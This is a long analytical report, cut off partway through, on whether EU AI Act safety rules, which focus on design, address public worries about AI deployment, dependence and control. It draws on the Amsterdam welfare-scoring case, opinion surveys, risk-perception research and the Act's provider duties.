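# Deployment, dependence and design as sources of public concern about AI, and what safety regulation can answer

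## The argument and the distinctions it rests on

People worry that artificial intelligence (AI) will take their jobs, spread false information, enable surveillance and leave them unable to think for themselves. Governments have begun to respond with legislation, much of which deals with the technology itself. The European Union's AI Act, for example, aims to promote "trustworthy AI", which the EU defines as lawful, ethical and robust. Much of the Act concerns how companies must design, test and document their products.

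Many people who study public attitudes think this leaves a gap, because citizens worry less about how companies build AI than about how organisations use it, how far people come to rely on it and who controls it. If they are right, a law could make every AI system on the market safe and well designed without addressing much of this worry. Whether they are right depends partly on what the public thinks and partly on what regulation is for.

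### A benefits office with an accurate system

Suppose a city's benefits office buys software that scores each application for the likelihood of fraud. Staff investigate applicants with high scores by asking for bank records, calling them in and sometimes visiting their homes. Suppose also that the software never flags an application that is in order, treats immigrants and natives alike, and can't be tampered with. No real system is this good, but imagining one shows which objections don't depend on errors.

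Quite a few concerns remain even if the system is always right. An applicant can refuse the scoring only by giving up the benefit. She has no one to whom she can appeal the decision to investigate her, because the caseworker did not make it and cannot explain it. She would have little to gain from an appeal, but she may still want a person to hear her. After a year without finding a mistake, the caseworkers stop checking. The office has let its experienced investigators go and rebuilt its procedures around one vendor's product, so it cannot leave that vendor when the price goes up or when a new city council wants to treat claimants differently.

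In this case, the *model* is the trained mathematical part of the software, which turns facts about an applicant into a score. An *AI system* is a product or service built on one or more models, with its interface, data and intended purpose. *Model safety* means that a model performs reliably, resists misuse and does what its makers and users intend. The imagined office's model fully meets this definition. The vendor is the *provider*, which under the AI Act means whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The office is the *deployer*, an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. A city that writes its own software can be both provider and deployer.

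The applicant has no defined role in the Act's list of definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces. The phrase "affected persons" appears there only in the definition of AI literacy, although other parts of the Act give her some rights. The list defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends. A fraud score can therefore perform perfectly in the legal sense while the people it scores object to its purpose.

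### Whether the objections survive good performance

Amsterdam came fairly close to running this case in practice. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model that used 15 characteristics of a welfare applicant to decide whose application deserved investigation. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city tested for bias, chose a type of model whose predictions people can interpret, and consulted widely, including with the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The city dropped some variables, such as age, after hearing from the council, but in March 2022 the council still told the city that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. The city's analysts got their first results from the model two months later, so the objection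 cannot have been a reaction to them.

The council's objection was also partly about design. Anke van der Vliet, a member, said that the possibility of a discriminatory computer system was one of its reasons. Smart Check's design then failed in a live pilot covering nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than the city had hoped, did no better than caseworkers at finding the cases that deserved scrutiny, and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the responsible official gave bias as the reason. The Amsterdam case shows that people may object to a use before they see any errors, but not whether they would have kept objecting to a system that made none.

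Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked people in the UK whether they would rather have a public servant or an AI program decide claims for Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. Answers ran from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as the humans, the average answer was 45.4, a slight preference for humans. Accuracy affected people's answers much more. On average, they would accept about five percentage points more false rejections for each week saved, and false rejections were more strongly linked to lost trust in government than speed was. Telling some participants that claimants could seek redress made no significant difference, which weighs against the view that the lack of an appeal is the main concern.

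A second British experiment seems to support the argument better. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had 1,198 people read short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare and bail, with the work done either by humans or by AI with clear benefits. Reading about beneficial AI raised trust in government by half a scale point, but it also raised people's sense of losing control. Among people who also read a paragraph about the state becoming dependent on AI and losing its own capacity, 81.6% felt a loss of control, against 45.4% of those who read about human staff. The first group had just been told about dependence, so the result shows how people react when someone points it out to them, not how often they think of it themselves.

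### Four kinds of concern

The objections in the benefits office are of different kinds. A *design concern* is a worry about the properties of the AI itself, such as errors, bias, security flaws or behaviour its makers did not intend. An applicant who fears a wrong score has a design concern, which the imagined system would resolve. Worries about *misalignment*, a model's pursuit of goals that its makers and users did not intend, are also design concerns.

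A *deployment concern* is a worry about where, by whom and for what purpose an AI system is used, even when it works as intended. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, showed how much purpose matters when he asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to social assistance but had not applied for it. The technique might be much the same, but the objection to being singled out by a fraud score would mostly disappear. *Misuse*, meaning harm done by people who use AI for harmful ends, is a deployment concern. So is job loss, at least on the most natural reading, since an employer who replaces staff with AI usually does so because the AI works. How job loss is classified matters a great deal because it ranks so high in polls.

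A *dependence concern* is a worry that people or institutions will rely on AI so much that they lose skills, judgement or the ability to do without it. It is broader than *overreliance*, which means accepting or depending on AI output more than its quality warrants. Caseworkers who accept every score from an error-free system are not overrelying on it, because the scores deserve acceptance, but they are still losing the ability to do the job themselves. Researchers categorise these concerns differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, groups trust in AI, emotional and material dependence, and use in unsuitable situations under one heading. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a public opinion study, has one category for the fear that the legal system will become locked in to the technology and another for incorrect or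 useless output.

Finally, a *control concern* is a worry about who holds power over AI and over the people subject to it, and whether anyone can check that power. The applicant with no one to appeal to has this concern, and so does a city councillor who finds that a vendor's contract has settled the city's welfare policy. For any task that a government hands to AI, Wuttke and colleagues ask whether anyone can understand the decisions, whether the government can take the task back, and whether people can challenge the outcome. Their term "dependency" covers both the lost expertise and the inability to leave, so it includes parts of what this report calls dependence and control.

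### Why the kinds overlap

Deployment, dependence and design are kinds of concern, and a single product feature can raise several of them. For example, a developer might train a chatbot to please its users. The chatbot agrees with them, flatters them and never seems tired of them, and some come to rely on it for decisions they used to make alone. The concern is about dependence, but it results from a design choice, so a rule about design could ease it.

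Safeguards built into a model can partly address concerns about how people use it. The European Policy Centre's *AI literacy is not a luxury* recounts that thousands of people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to "nudify" images. A model that reliably refused such requests would prevent much of the harm.

People also mix these kinds of concern when they talk about AI. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), an analysis of online discussion among chatbot users, found that users discussing technical risk used "alignment", "safety" and "model" alongside "control" and "rules". Under the same theme, it found frustration with an institution that had replaced its human support staff with AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitudes in different sectors, found worries about jobs, privacy and lost human oversight in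 all of them. Designers can improve explainability, and the review found that a lack of it often makes these worries worse.

So knowing what a worry is about does not settle what would relieve it. In the benefits office, a provider could build in a button that lets an applicant request a human review. The button is part of the system's design, but the deployer decides whether there is a caseworker with the time and authority to overturn a score.

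### The argument in four premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Most public concern about AI is about deployment, dependence and control.
2. Safety regulation acts mainly on design.
3. Better design would leave those concerns largely unmet.
4. Regulation ought to answer public concern.

If all four premises are true, safety regulation leaves most public concern unaddressed, and lawmakers should do more to address it. Any one premise could be false even if the others are true, and each depends on different kinds of evidence.

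Premise 1, about what people worry about most, would be in doubt if people who can answer in their own words mostly named errors, bias or unreliable output. The polls are mixed. Job loss (64%) and cognitive dependency (56%) were the top concerns in a poll of Americans by the AI developer Anthropic. But 89% of UK adults in a late-2025 poll agreed that AI products should be held back until they are proved safe, according to the Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*. How much the UK figure weakens the premise depends on what people mean by "safe", a word that *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023) points out has no agreed definition. A respondent who wants AI to be safe may be thinking of a model that makes no mistakes, or of not losing her benefits because of a computer's decision.

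Anyone can check premise 2 by reading the law. The premise would fail if the AI Act put substantial duties on deployers, banned some uses no matter how good the system is, or gave affected people ways to contest decisions. The Act does each of these to some extent, so the dispute is over the word "mainly".

Premise 3, the claim that better design would leave these concerns unmet, is the premise most open to challenge from evidence. The British welfare experiment already counts somewhat against it, because if accuracy affects people's views more than a right of redress does, improving accuracy answers a good part of what bothers them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of citizens in several countries, is further evidence against it. The study found broad support for putting safety ahead of innovation, especially among those who saw AI as risky and uncertain. Lima, Gil Gasiola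 and colleagues (2026), in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, concluded that people might support minimum standards for all AI systems. But people who want standards can want other things too. In a UK survey described in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 65% backed procedures for appealing against AI decisions, which a better model does not supply. Premise 3 would be refuted if evidence showed that people stop worrying about deployment, dependence and control once they learn that a system meets a high standard.

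No poll can establish premise 4, because it is a claim about what lawmakers ought to do. Field Reid and colleagues work for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body founded on the principle that decisions about AI are not legitimate without the views of the people it affects most. One objection is that the public may fear the wrong things, and a regulator who attends only to common worries could miss a rare but terrible danger. Members of the public also disagree with one another. Dong and colleagues found that welfare claimants in the UK were more averse to AI decisions than other people, by 5.7 points on the 100-point scale. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were to accept AI, even when they stood to earn money by guessing correctly. A government that followed majority opinion on AI in the benefits office would therefore be following people who misjudge claimants'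 views. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, a report on British social attitudes, found that people on the right saw more benefit than cause for concern in using AI to assess welfare eligibility, while people on the left saw the opposite. A more cautious premise would ask regulation to answer well-founded concerns, but somebody would still have to decide which concerns are well founded.

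### Where the argument comes from

No single author appears to have made the whole argument, so it has to be assembled from several literatures. Opinion research shows what people worry about, legal scholarship explains what the rules cover, and philosophy and political science explain why a good system may still deserve suspicion. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026), a short legal essay, contributes the observation that the AI Act promotes trustworthy AI without setting any explicit goal for human trust.

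*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of premise 3. It disputes the assumption that people will, and should, trust a system once it has met a checklist of requirements such as fairness, robustness and transparency. The paper imagines a certified system that predicts a person's future illnesses, used by a health insurer to raise premiums or refuse cover. The customer has reason to distrust it despite the certificate. The insurer profits from overestimating her risk. This incentive exists even if the insurer never acts on it, and better engineering does not remove it. She may also think that a machine should not make such a decision at all. Paaßen and colleagues call this stance healthy distrust, and they argue that it is directed at a particular use of a system in a particular social setting.

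They acknowledge that distrust of this sort can delay useful systems, and that a person who distrusts a system at work or in a welfare office often has to put up with it anyway. For the second reason, they think individual wariness needs institutional or regulatory help. Their philosophical argument gives reasons why some people would be right to distrust a well-made system, but leaves open how many people do.

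## Theories of risk and trust: why a safe system may still worry people

People argued over whether the public fears the right things long before AI. From the 1960s on, engineers calculated that a nuclear power station would kill very few people, but many people still did not want to live near one. Psychologists tried to explain why, and other researchers later asked what makes people trust a technology or the organisation that runs it. Both lines of research are relevant to premise 3, the claim that better design would leave much public concern unaddressed.

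### Equal expected harm and unequal concern

*Expected harm* is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all possible harms. Suppose that rock climbing in some region kills ten climbers a year, and that a chemical plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 of its neighbours. The expected harm is ten deaths a year in both cases. An analyst who counts only expected deaths should find them equally worrying, but most people would worry more about the plant.

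In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to quantify such differences. He compared accident records with estimates of what each activity was worth, rather than asking people what they thought, and assumed that a society accepted the risks it had put up with for years. This method is known as revealed preference. Starr estimated that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also estimated that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so that people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

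Starr's numbers have held up less well than his idea. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) repeated his analysis with the same data and got different results. His curve for involuntary risks had only four points, including one for natural hazards, to which he had assigned no benefit. Without that point, the exponent relating risk to benefit rose from three to about six. For voluntary risks, it fell from three to 1.8. The two new curves crossed, so no single ratio could describe the gap between them. The inputs were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk altogether matter a good deal to whether people accept it. They also noted that accident records measure how dangerous an activity was, which may differ from how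 dangerous people thought it was.

The psychologist Paul Slovic asked people directly. His 1987 article *Perception of Risk* summarised about a decade of studies in which people rated dozens of hazards, such as pesticides and handguns, on characteristics like how new each one was, how well they could control it and how much they dreaded it. Slovic and his colleagues used factor analysis to identify ratings that rise and fall together, and most of the characteristics fell into two groups. "Dread risk" combined dread with lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair split of risks and benefits. "Unknown risk" covered hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. The higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the riskier people judged it and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Voluntariness, which Starr had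 treated as the main influence, was one of several.

In one comparison of 30 hazards, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth. Laypeople and experts were largely using the word "risk" for different things. Factual error doesn't explain the gap very well, because laypeople's estimates of yearly deaths roughly resembled the technical ones. But when asked how *risky* something was, laypeople gave answers that departed from their own estimates of deaths, whereas experts' answers followed the death figures closely.

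This is why equal expected harm can produce unequal concern. Expected harm doesn't account for the differences between the climbers' situation and the neighbours'. The climbers chose their risk, can manage it and get the enjoyment. The neighbours didn't choose theirs, can't prevent an accident and may get little from the plant, and a single accident could destroy their whole town.

An applicant to the imagined benefits office is in much the same position as the neighbours. She did not choose computer scoring, she can't observe or influence it, and most of the benefit goes to the office. On Slovic's account, she might well worry even if the model never made a mistake. This is a prediction by analogy, though, because the psychometric studies mostly concerned hazards that injure or kill. The same account gives some reasons to doubt premise 3. A provider can make a score less "unknown" by showing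 and explaining it, and unfamiliarity tends to fade with use, but design can do much less about who chose the system and who gains from it.

### How the EU turned trust into acceptable risk

People who can't control a risk must rely on others who can, so whether they worry depends partly on whether they trust those others. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) argues that the European Commission simplified the matter by treating whether AI deserves trust as the same question as whether its risks are acceptable.

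The argument starts from the Commission's motives. In a 2020 policy paper, the Commission named lack of trust as a main factor holding back the use of AI in Europe. No government can order people to trust something, so the Commission set out to make AI deserve trust and to signal to people that it did. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act banned uses with unacceptable risks. High-risk systems had to undergo an assessment before they went on sale, and any risks left over had to be acceptable. The proposal in effect treated systems that passed the assessment as trustworthy.

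Someone still has to make the value judgement about which risks are acceptable. No test can determine how many honest claimants the benefits office may investigate for each fraudster it catches. Laux and colleagues observe that under the proposal this judgement fell mostly to developers. Developers know their systems best, but they also want to sell them. Neither the proposal nor the final Act defined a role for the people an AI system makes decisions about, though the Commission hoped to win their trust.

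Studies find that people who trust the institutions managing a risk also tend to consider the risk acceptable, but it is unclear which causes which. If trust comes first, the AI Act can reassure people only if they already trust the Act and those who enforce it. If acceptance comes first, trust will depend on how AI affects people's lives and on their general attitude to it, and laypeople may see the risks quite differently from the experts who approved them. Either way, certification does not by itself produce trust, so people may distrust a certified system even if it deserves trust, and they may also trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

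Efforts to build trust can backfire. Laux and colleagues cite a British requirement for detailed annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories. This openness was meant to make science more trustworthy, but it seems only to have increased public mistrust of scientists and drug companies. Some groups also have good reasons, such as past discrimination by institutions, to discount official assurances that others accept.

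Laux and colleagues limit their conclusions to AI in public services, where people often can't go elsewhere and pay for the service through their taxes anyway. They reviewed 71 papers, 38 of them mainly normative and 33 mainly empirical, and found that researchers define trust in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. They therefore consider it uncertain whether the Act will create trust. They were writing about the proposed Act, and the final version gives affected people some rights that the proposal did not. They recommend continuing checks, communication and accountability, covering the institution as well as the technology, instead of a single verdict before sale. The Regulatory Review highlights one of their more concrete suggestions, to put laypeople on the boards that assess AI risks.

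*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* reads the Act more favourably, as a division of labour in which specialists do the checking and everyone else relies on the result. A high-risk system carries the CE mark, the sign of conformity also found on toys and electrical goods in Europe, and human regulators oversee the process behind it. Hardly any lift passengers have examined the cable, but it would be odd to call their confidence in the inspection certificate misplaced.

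The comparison with a lift works well for design concerns but less well for the benefits office, because the office, unlike a lift, has its own interest in what happens to the people who use it. The applicant can learn something from the CE mark about the product the office bought, but very little about why the office bought it or what happens to her after the software flags her.

### Who is there to trust?

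Bareis (2024), in *The trustification of AI*, finds that the EU's framework for trustworthy AI does not define trust. He argues that the EU presents the whole system of conformity assessment as trustworthy, so the reasoning is nearly circular: AI in Europe deserves trust because the EU has dealt with it. Users still have to trust the companies that assess themselves and the outside bodies that assess other companies.

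The subtitle of the legal essay *Beyond Trustworthy AI* calls the danger "displaced trust". The essay distinguishes trust between people from trust in institutions and asks whether either plays any real part in the law. Displacement could mean that people place in a product label the confidence they would normally place in a caseworker, or in the welfare office as an institution. Even an accurate label does not give them someone who can reconsider a decision or apologise for it.

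Some philosophers think that trust in AI is a mistake from the start. Bareis quotes the philosopher Karen Jones, who wrote that her old car "is reliable rather than trustworthy" because only things with wills can be trusted. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion based on what trust is for. Trust helps people cope with the vulnerability of depending on one another, because the trusted person can respond to that vulnerability. A friend who knows that you are counting on her has a reason to turn up. The article argues that today's AI systems can't respond in this way, so people should instead trust those who can and whom others can hold responsible.

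Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting!*, defend the idea of trustworthy AI against this criticism. They argue that both sides have neglected the values that go into designing and using an AI system, and that these values give "trustworthy" a meaning beyond "reliable". Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, judge the organisations behind the technology by attributes such as transparency, fairness and compliance with the law.

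The dispute is partly about the word "trust", and nobody needs to settle it to regulate AI. But it affects how to interpret survey answers. A respondent who says she does not trust AI may mean that she does not trust the company that built it or the office that uses it. If so, her answer is poor evidence of a concern about design, and a better model would give her no new reason to trust either organisation.

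### Dependence as a source of vulnerability

To trust someone is to be open to harm if they let you down. *In AI We Trust* includes this vulnerability in its definition of trust, along with dependence on what the trusted party does. Several writers on AI start from this vulnerability and ask what position a system puts people in, as well as how often it fails.

People can become more vulnerable as a system becomes more reliable, because they may depend on it more. Suppose a clinic uses software that fails once in 100 cases, and its doctors check everything, so that each failure causes one unit of harm. A better version fails once in 1,000 cases, but the doctors stop checking and gradually forget how, so each failure now causes 20 units. Expected harm per case has doubled, from 0.01 to 0.02, although the software is ten times as reliable. The numbers are invented, and with a small enough loss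 of skill the better version would reduce expected harm. Experiments are needed to establish how far people actually stop checking.

*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on AI that behaves like a person, separates three sources of vulnerability. *Inherent* vulnerability comes with being human, since everyone gets ill and needs care. *Situational* vulnerability comes from circumstances such as poverty, bereavement or isolation. *Pathogenic* vulnerability comes from measures that were meant to help. For example, a lonely man who talks to a companion chatbot every night may feel better for a while but lose touch with the few friends he had, which leaves him more isolated even if the software never malfunctions.

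Strange (2024), in *Beyond 'Our product is trusted!'*, reports that some migrants in Europe no longer felt able to contact their doctors when consultations moved online during the pandemic. They had lived under authoritarian governments and associated sharing sensitive information digitally with control by people who wished them harm. More accurate diagnosis would not have addressed that fear. Strange also describes how hospitals become dependent on an AI tool once it carries data that their other departments use. The hospital then finds it harder to drop the tool at the next round of purchasing, and the tool affects which other technologies the hospital can use. A few large firms own most of the computing facilities behind such tools, so concern about dependence also becomes concern about control.

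This dependence would matter less if the powerful party had good reason to look after the weaker one. Stamboliev (2026), in *A Democratic View on Trustworthy AI*, uses the political theorist Russell Hardin's idea of trust as "encapsulated interest", which roughly means that I can trust you if you have your own reasons to take my interests seriously. She accepts that accuracy, robustness, safety and lawfulness are necessary, but argues that they aren't enough to protect citizens' interests. In Paaßen and colleagues' example, the health insurer that profits from overestimating a customer's risk would fail Hardin's test however well its software worked.

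If everyone is always vulnerable, the vulnerability account gives a regulator little help in deciding whom to protect first. Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, human vulnerability and multi-level resilience*, argues that AI worsens old vulnerabilities and creates new ones, but also considers the objections that thinking in terms of vulnerability can obscure who is to blame and deny people's autonomy. The man with the chatbot, for example, might resent an official who decided he was too fragile to use it.

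The AI Act avoids some of this vagueness by tying one of its bans to particular kinds of vulnerability, including disability and a person's social or economic situation. But this also leaves people out. A commentary on the Oxford University Press blog (2024) lists victims of gender-based violence, employees, gamblers and patients without disabilities among those the wording does not clearly cover. Most of them are vulnerable because of a relationship or a habit, and dependence on AI tends to arise in the same way.

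### When safety belongs to the whole organisation

So far "safe" has meant that a model works properly. Engineers who study accidents use the word more broadly, which complicates the whole argument. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies the *system safety* tradition to AI, drawing on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field. In this tradition, safety is a property of the whole system, including the software, its operators, the people subject to it, the work instructions and the management. Engineers can measure the reliability of one component separately, but not its safety, which depends on what happens around it.

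High reliability is therefore not enough for safety. Dobbe's example is facial recognition. When someone uses it maliciously to single out a group, it can do more harm if it works perfectly. High reliability is not always necessary either. Weather forecasts used in aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because crews get updated measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. Dobbe criticises the International AI Safety Report, a 2025 survey by 96 experts, for defining safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. He thinks this definition limits attention to the technology and hides other remedies, such as staff training, working procedures and outright bans.

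On this view, many of the objections in the benefits office count as safety concerns. Caseworkers who no longer check the scores are a hazard, even while the scores are right, because nobody will notice when circumstances change and the scores go wrong. Losing the experienced investigators is a hazard too. Keeping some of them on, or giving caseworkers enough time to disagree with the software, would be a safety measure in the ordinary engineering sense. An inspector of an airline or a chemical plant would routinely ask about such things.

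If that is what safety means, the contrast between safety and deployment partly disappears, and premise 3 becomes much weaker. A regulator who took system safety seriously would already address many concerns about deployment and dependence. The complaint about the AI Act would then be that it covers too little of what safety involves. Dobbe makes roughly this complaint. He thinks enforcement of the Act relies on technical product standards, that these can never be sufficient, and that organisations and authorities will have to add their own measures.

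Some of the contrast remains. To manage hazards, somebody must first decide which outcomes count as harm. A city council might decide that catching fraud justifies home visits to suspected claimants, and its welfare office could then run a system with trained staff, regular audits and no accidents. An applicant who thinks the city should not single out poor people for this treatment would still object. Dobbe's facial recognition example already stretches "safety" to cover cases where the purpose is the problem. If every objectionable purpose is a safety problem, the term no longer gives safety engineers usable guidance, and a political disagreement starts to look like a technical one.

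Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, instead defines safety narrowly and argues that safety in this sense is necessary but insufficient. His main example is a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons linked to race or gender. This can happen without an ordinary bug or a hack. Because the system gives no reasons, the applicant can't show what happened, and the employer can go on calling it safe. Deepak P. fears that the label will make harmful uses seem respectable. He also suggests that talk of AI safety has already influenced the AI Act, but his evidence is a change of wording between the 2021 draft and a December 2023 press release, which shows little about the law itself.

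Dobbe and Deepak P. would probably agree on most practical questions about the benefits office, but they disagree about whether to widen the meaning of safety or to ask for other things besides safety. The choice matters for the four-premise argument because premise 3 is plausible for model safety and much harder to defend for system safety.

### Should regulation follow public concern?

Even if the first three premises were true, it would not follow that lawmakers should do what worried people want. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known case for caution about following public opinion on risk. As Laux and colleagues summarise his position, laypeople and politicians regularly fail to weigh costs against benefits when they deal with a new technology, so experts should make these assessments. Sunstein explains in his books on fear and regulation that these failures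 happen because people judge a danger by how easily they can remember an example of it and, when an outcome is frightening enough, pay little attention to how unlikely it is. A government that follows public alarm may spend heavily on rare, dramatic dangers while more people die from common, less striking ones.

The main reply comes from Slovic, who found that laypeople can estimate deaths fairly well and still rate nuclear power as riskier than experts do. Ignorance therefore can't be the whole explanation. Laypeople also weigh fairness, control and the possibility of catastrophe, which experts' estimates usually omit. Slovic concluded that public attitudes contain wisdom as well as error. Laux and colleagues argue from political theory that knowing more about a risk does not entitle experts to more say over which risks everyone else must bear.

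The two positions are closer than they seem. Sunstein accepts that governments should respect the public's values and wants them to resist only its mistakes, but the two can be hard to tell apart. A claimant who calls fraud scoring dangerous may be wrong about how often it errs but still have a fair complaint that nobody asked her. One way to separate mistakes from values is to give people the facts and see how much of their concern remains. Dong and colleagues found a slight preference for human staff even when an AI performed equally well. This suggests that a small part of the worry was unrelated to performance, at least for that benefit and that way of asking.

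Sunstein's case is also stronger for some harms than for others. An expert can count deaths and compare them with the cost of preventing them. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the risks the AI Act addresses are hard to regulate in this way because many of them are risks to fundamental rights and societal values. There is no agreed unit for a loss of dignity, and expertise in machine learning does not help to find one. The case for relying on experts also presumably assumes that they are disinterested. A provider that assesses its own product has the expertise but also a financial interest in the result, so someone could agree entirely with Sunstein and still object to the Act's provision for self-assessment.

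More participation would still require judgement. Dong and colleagues found that non-claimants tend to misjudge claimants' views, so a board of randomly chosen citizens overseeing a welfare system would also need seats reserved for claimants.

Much of the disagreement about premise 4 is over what "answer" means. A regulator can respond to a worry in at least three ways. It can *prevent the harm*, by making the feared event less likely or less serious. It can *correct the worry*, by showing people that they have a fact wrong. Or it can *answer the worry* in a narrower sense, by giving people what they are asking for or telling them why they can't have it.

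Preventing harm, correcting a mistaken belief and answering an objection often require different actions. If the applicant wrongly believes that the software reads her private messages, there is no harm to prevent, and a clear explanation would correct her belief. If she fears a wrong score, better testing prevents harm, but she may keep worrying because she has no way of knowing about the tests. If she objects that the city never asked claimants whether they wanted the system, accuracy figures don't prevent anything she fears or correct a mistake. The city could answer her by holding a proper consultation and explaining its decision, even if it then kept the system.

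Reassuring the public can be dangerous, because a good publicity campaign can reduce worry without reducing harm. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* points out that some distrust is useful, since watchful people help keep institutions in check. A regulator that measured its success by how far public concern fell would have a reason to persuade people to be less watchful.

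Premise 4 is hard to accept if it means that regulation should give people whatever they ask for, but much easier if it means that officials owe them a reasoned response, which may include telling them they are mistaken. Even then, public concern can't be a regulator's only guide. A rule requiring the benefits office to keep a few trained investigators would protect claimants if the software failed, but most claimants would never have thought to ask for it.

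## What the EU AI Act asks of those who make AI and those who use it

The AI Act requires a benefits office to give somebody the training and authority to oversee its software, but it doesn't require the office to keep a few trained investigators. The software's maker must design the product so that the person overseeing it can overrule it. The Act sets out the maker's duty in much more detail than the office's. Premise 2, the claim that safety regulation acts mainly on design, depends on whether the rest of the Act also regulates makers in more detail than users.

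### From voluntary guidelines to product law

The EU's idea of "trustworthy AI" comes from a Commission-appointed High-Level Expert Group, which published ethics guidelines in April 2019. The group's purpose was to ensure that citizens trusted AI, according to *An Intelligent Trust AI White Paper*, a briefing from the Irish think tank IIEA. The guidelines set out seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the well-being of society and the environment.

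In 2020 the group turned these into a checklist for developers. Some of the questions went well beyond the product, such as whether a system could de-skill workers or encourage addictive behaviour, which are both dependence concerns. But *EU White Paper on AI*, a commentary by the law firm Stephens Scown, points out that the checklist had no legal authority and organisations could ignore it.

The European Commission set out options for binding rules on AI in a White Paper in February 2020, partly because it feared that differing national laws would weaken citizens' trust. It later described the goal as an "ecosystem of trust", with requirements strong enough to give people the confidence to embrace AI.

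A public consultation on the White Paper ran until June 2020 and drew more than 1,200 responses, 31% of them from citizens and 29% from companies and business associations. Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes findings from public consultation on AI* reports that 42% wanted a new regulatory framework, 33% wanted changes to existing law, and only 3% thought existing law was enough. Of the respondents, 42.5% supported limiting compulsory requirements to high-risk applications, while 30.6% had doubts. Support for this limit was reportedly higher among businesses (55%) than among citizens (39%).

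That gap suggests that the citizens who responded wanted rules to cover more systems than businesses did. It is weak evidence of whether those citizens wanted rules on design or on use, and people who answer a Commission consultation are hardly typical of the public.

The Commission kept the limit in its 2021 proposal, and the European Parliament and Council adopted the *Artificial Intelligence Act* in 2024. The Act turned the expert group's requirements on oversight, robustness, data and transparency into legal duties for high-risk systems. It left most of the material on social well-being, including de-skilling, to voluntary codes of conduct.

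The Act works much like EU law on toys or lifts. Lawmakers set general requirements, standards bodies set the technical details, manufacturers show that their products comply, and authorities check products on the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the current law. Article 1 gives the Act's purpose as improving the internal market and promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. This definition is close to expected harm and, like it, leaves out who chose a risk and who benefits from it.

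### What providers must do before they sell

High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The second is AI for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which cover eight areas, including hiring, education, policing, migration and access to public benefits. The fraud score in the imagined benefits office would probably belong to the second group.

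Articles 8 to 17 tell the provider of a high-risk system what to do. It must:

- identify the system's risks and reduce them (Article 9);
- train and test the system on relevant and sufficiently representative data (Article 10);
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logging (Articles 11 and 12);
- supply instructions that allow deployers to interpret the output (Article 13);
- make human oversight possible (Article 14);
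- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

Article 8 sets out the general obligation to meet these requirements, and Articles 16 and 17 add administrative duties, such as running a quality management system.

A clause in Article 9 supports premise 2 quite directly, because it requires providers to manage only the risks they can reasonably reduce through design and development or by supplying adequate technical information. If a city sends investigators to the homes of people on benefits, the software company can't do much about that through design, so the clause doesn't cover it.

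The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, describes the high-risk requirements in similar terms. One of its recitals, the introductory passages that explain a law's purpose, says that they address "specific risks inherent to AI systems", such as bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. All five are design concerns, but the recital is about how the Act fits with other product legislation, so it was likely to emphasise technical risks.

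Before selling the system, the provider must show that it meets the requirements, a process known as *conformity assessment*. The provider does this itself for most uses listed in Annex III, where only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor.

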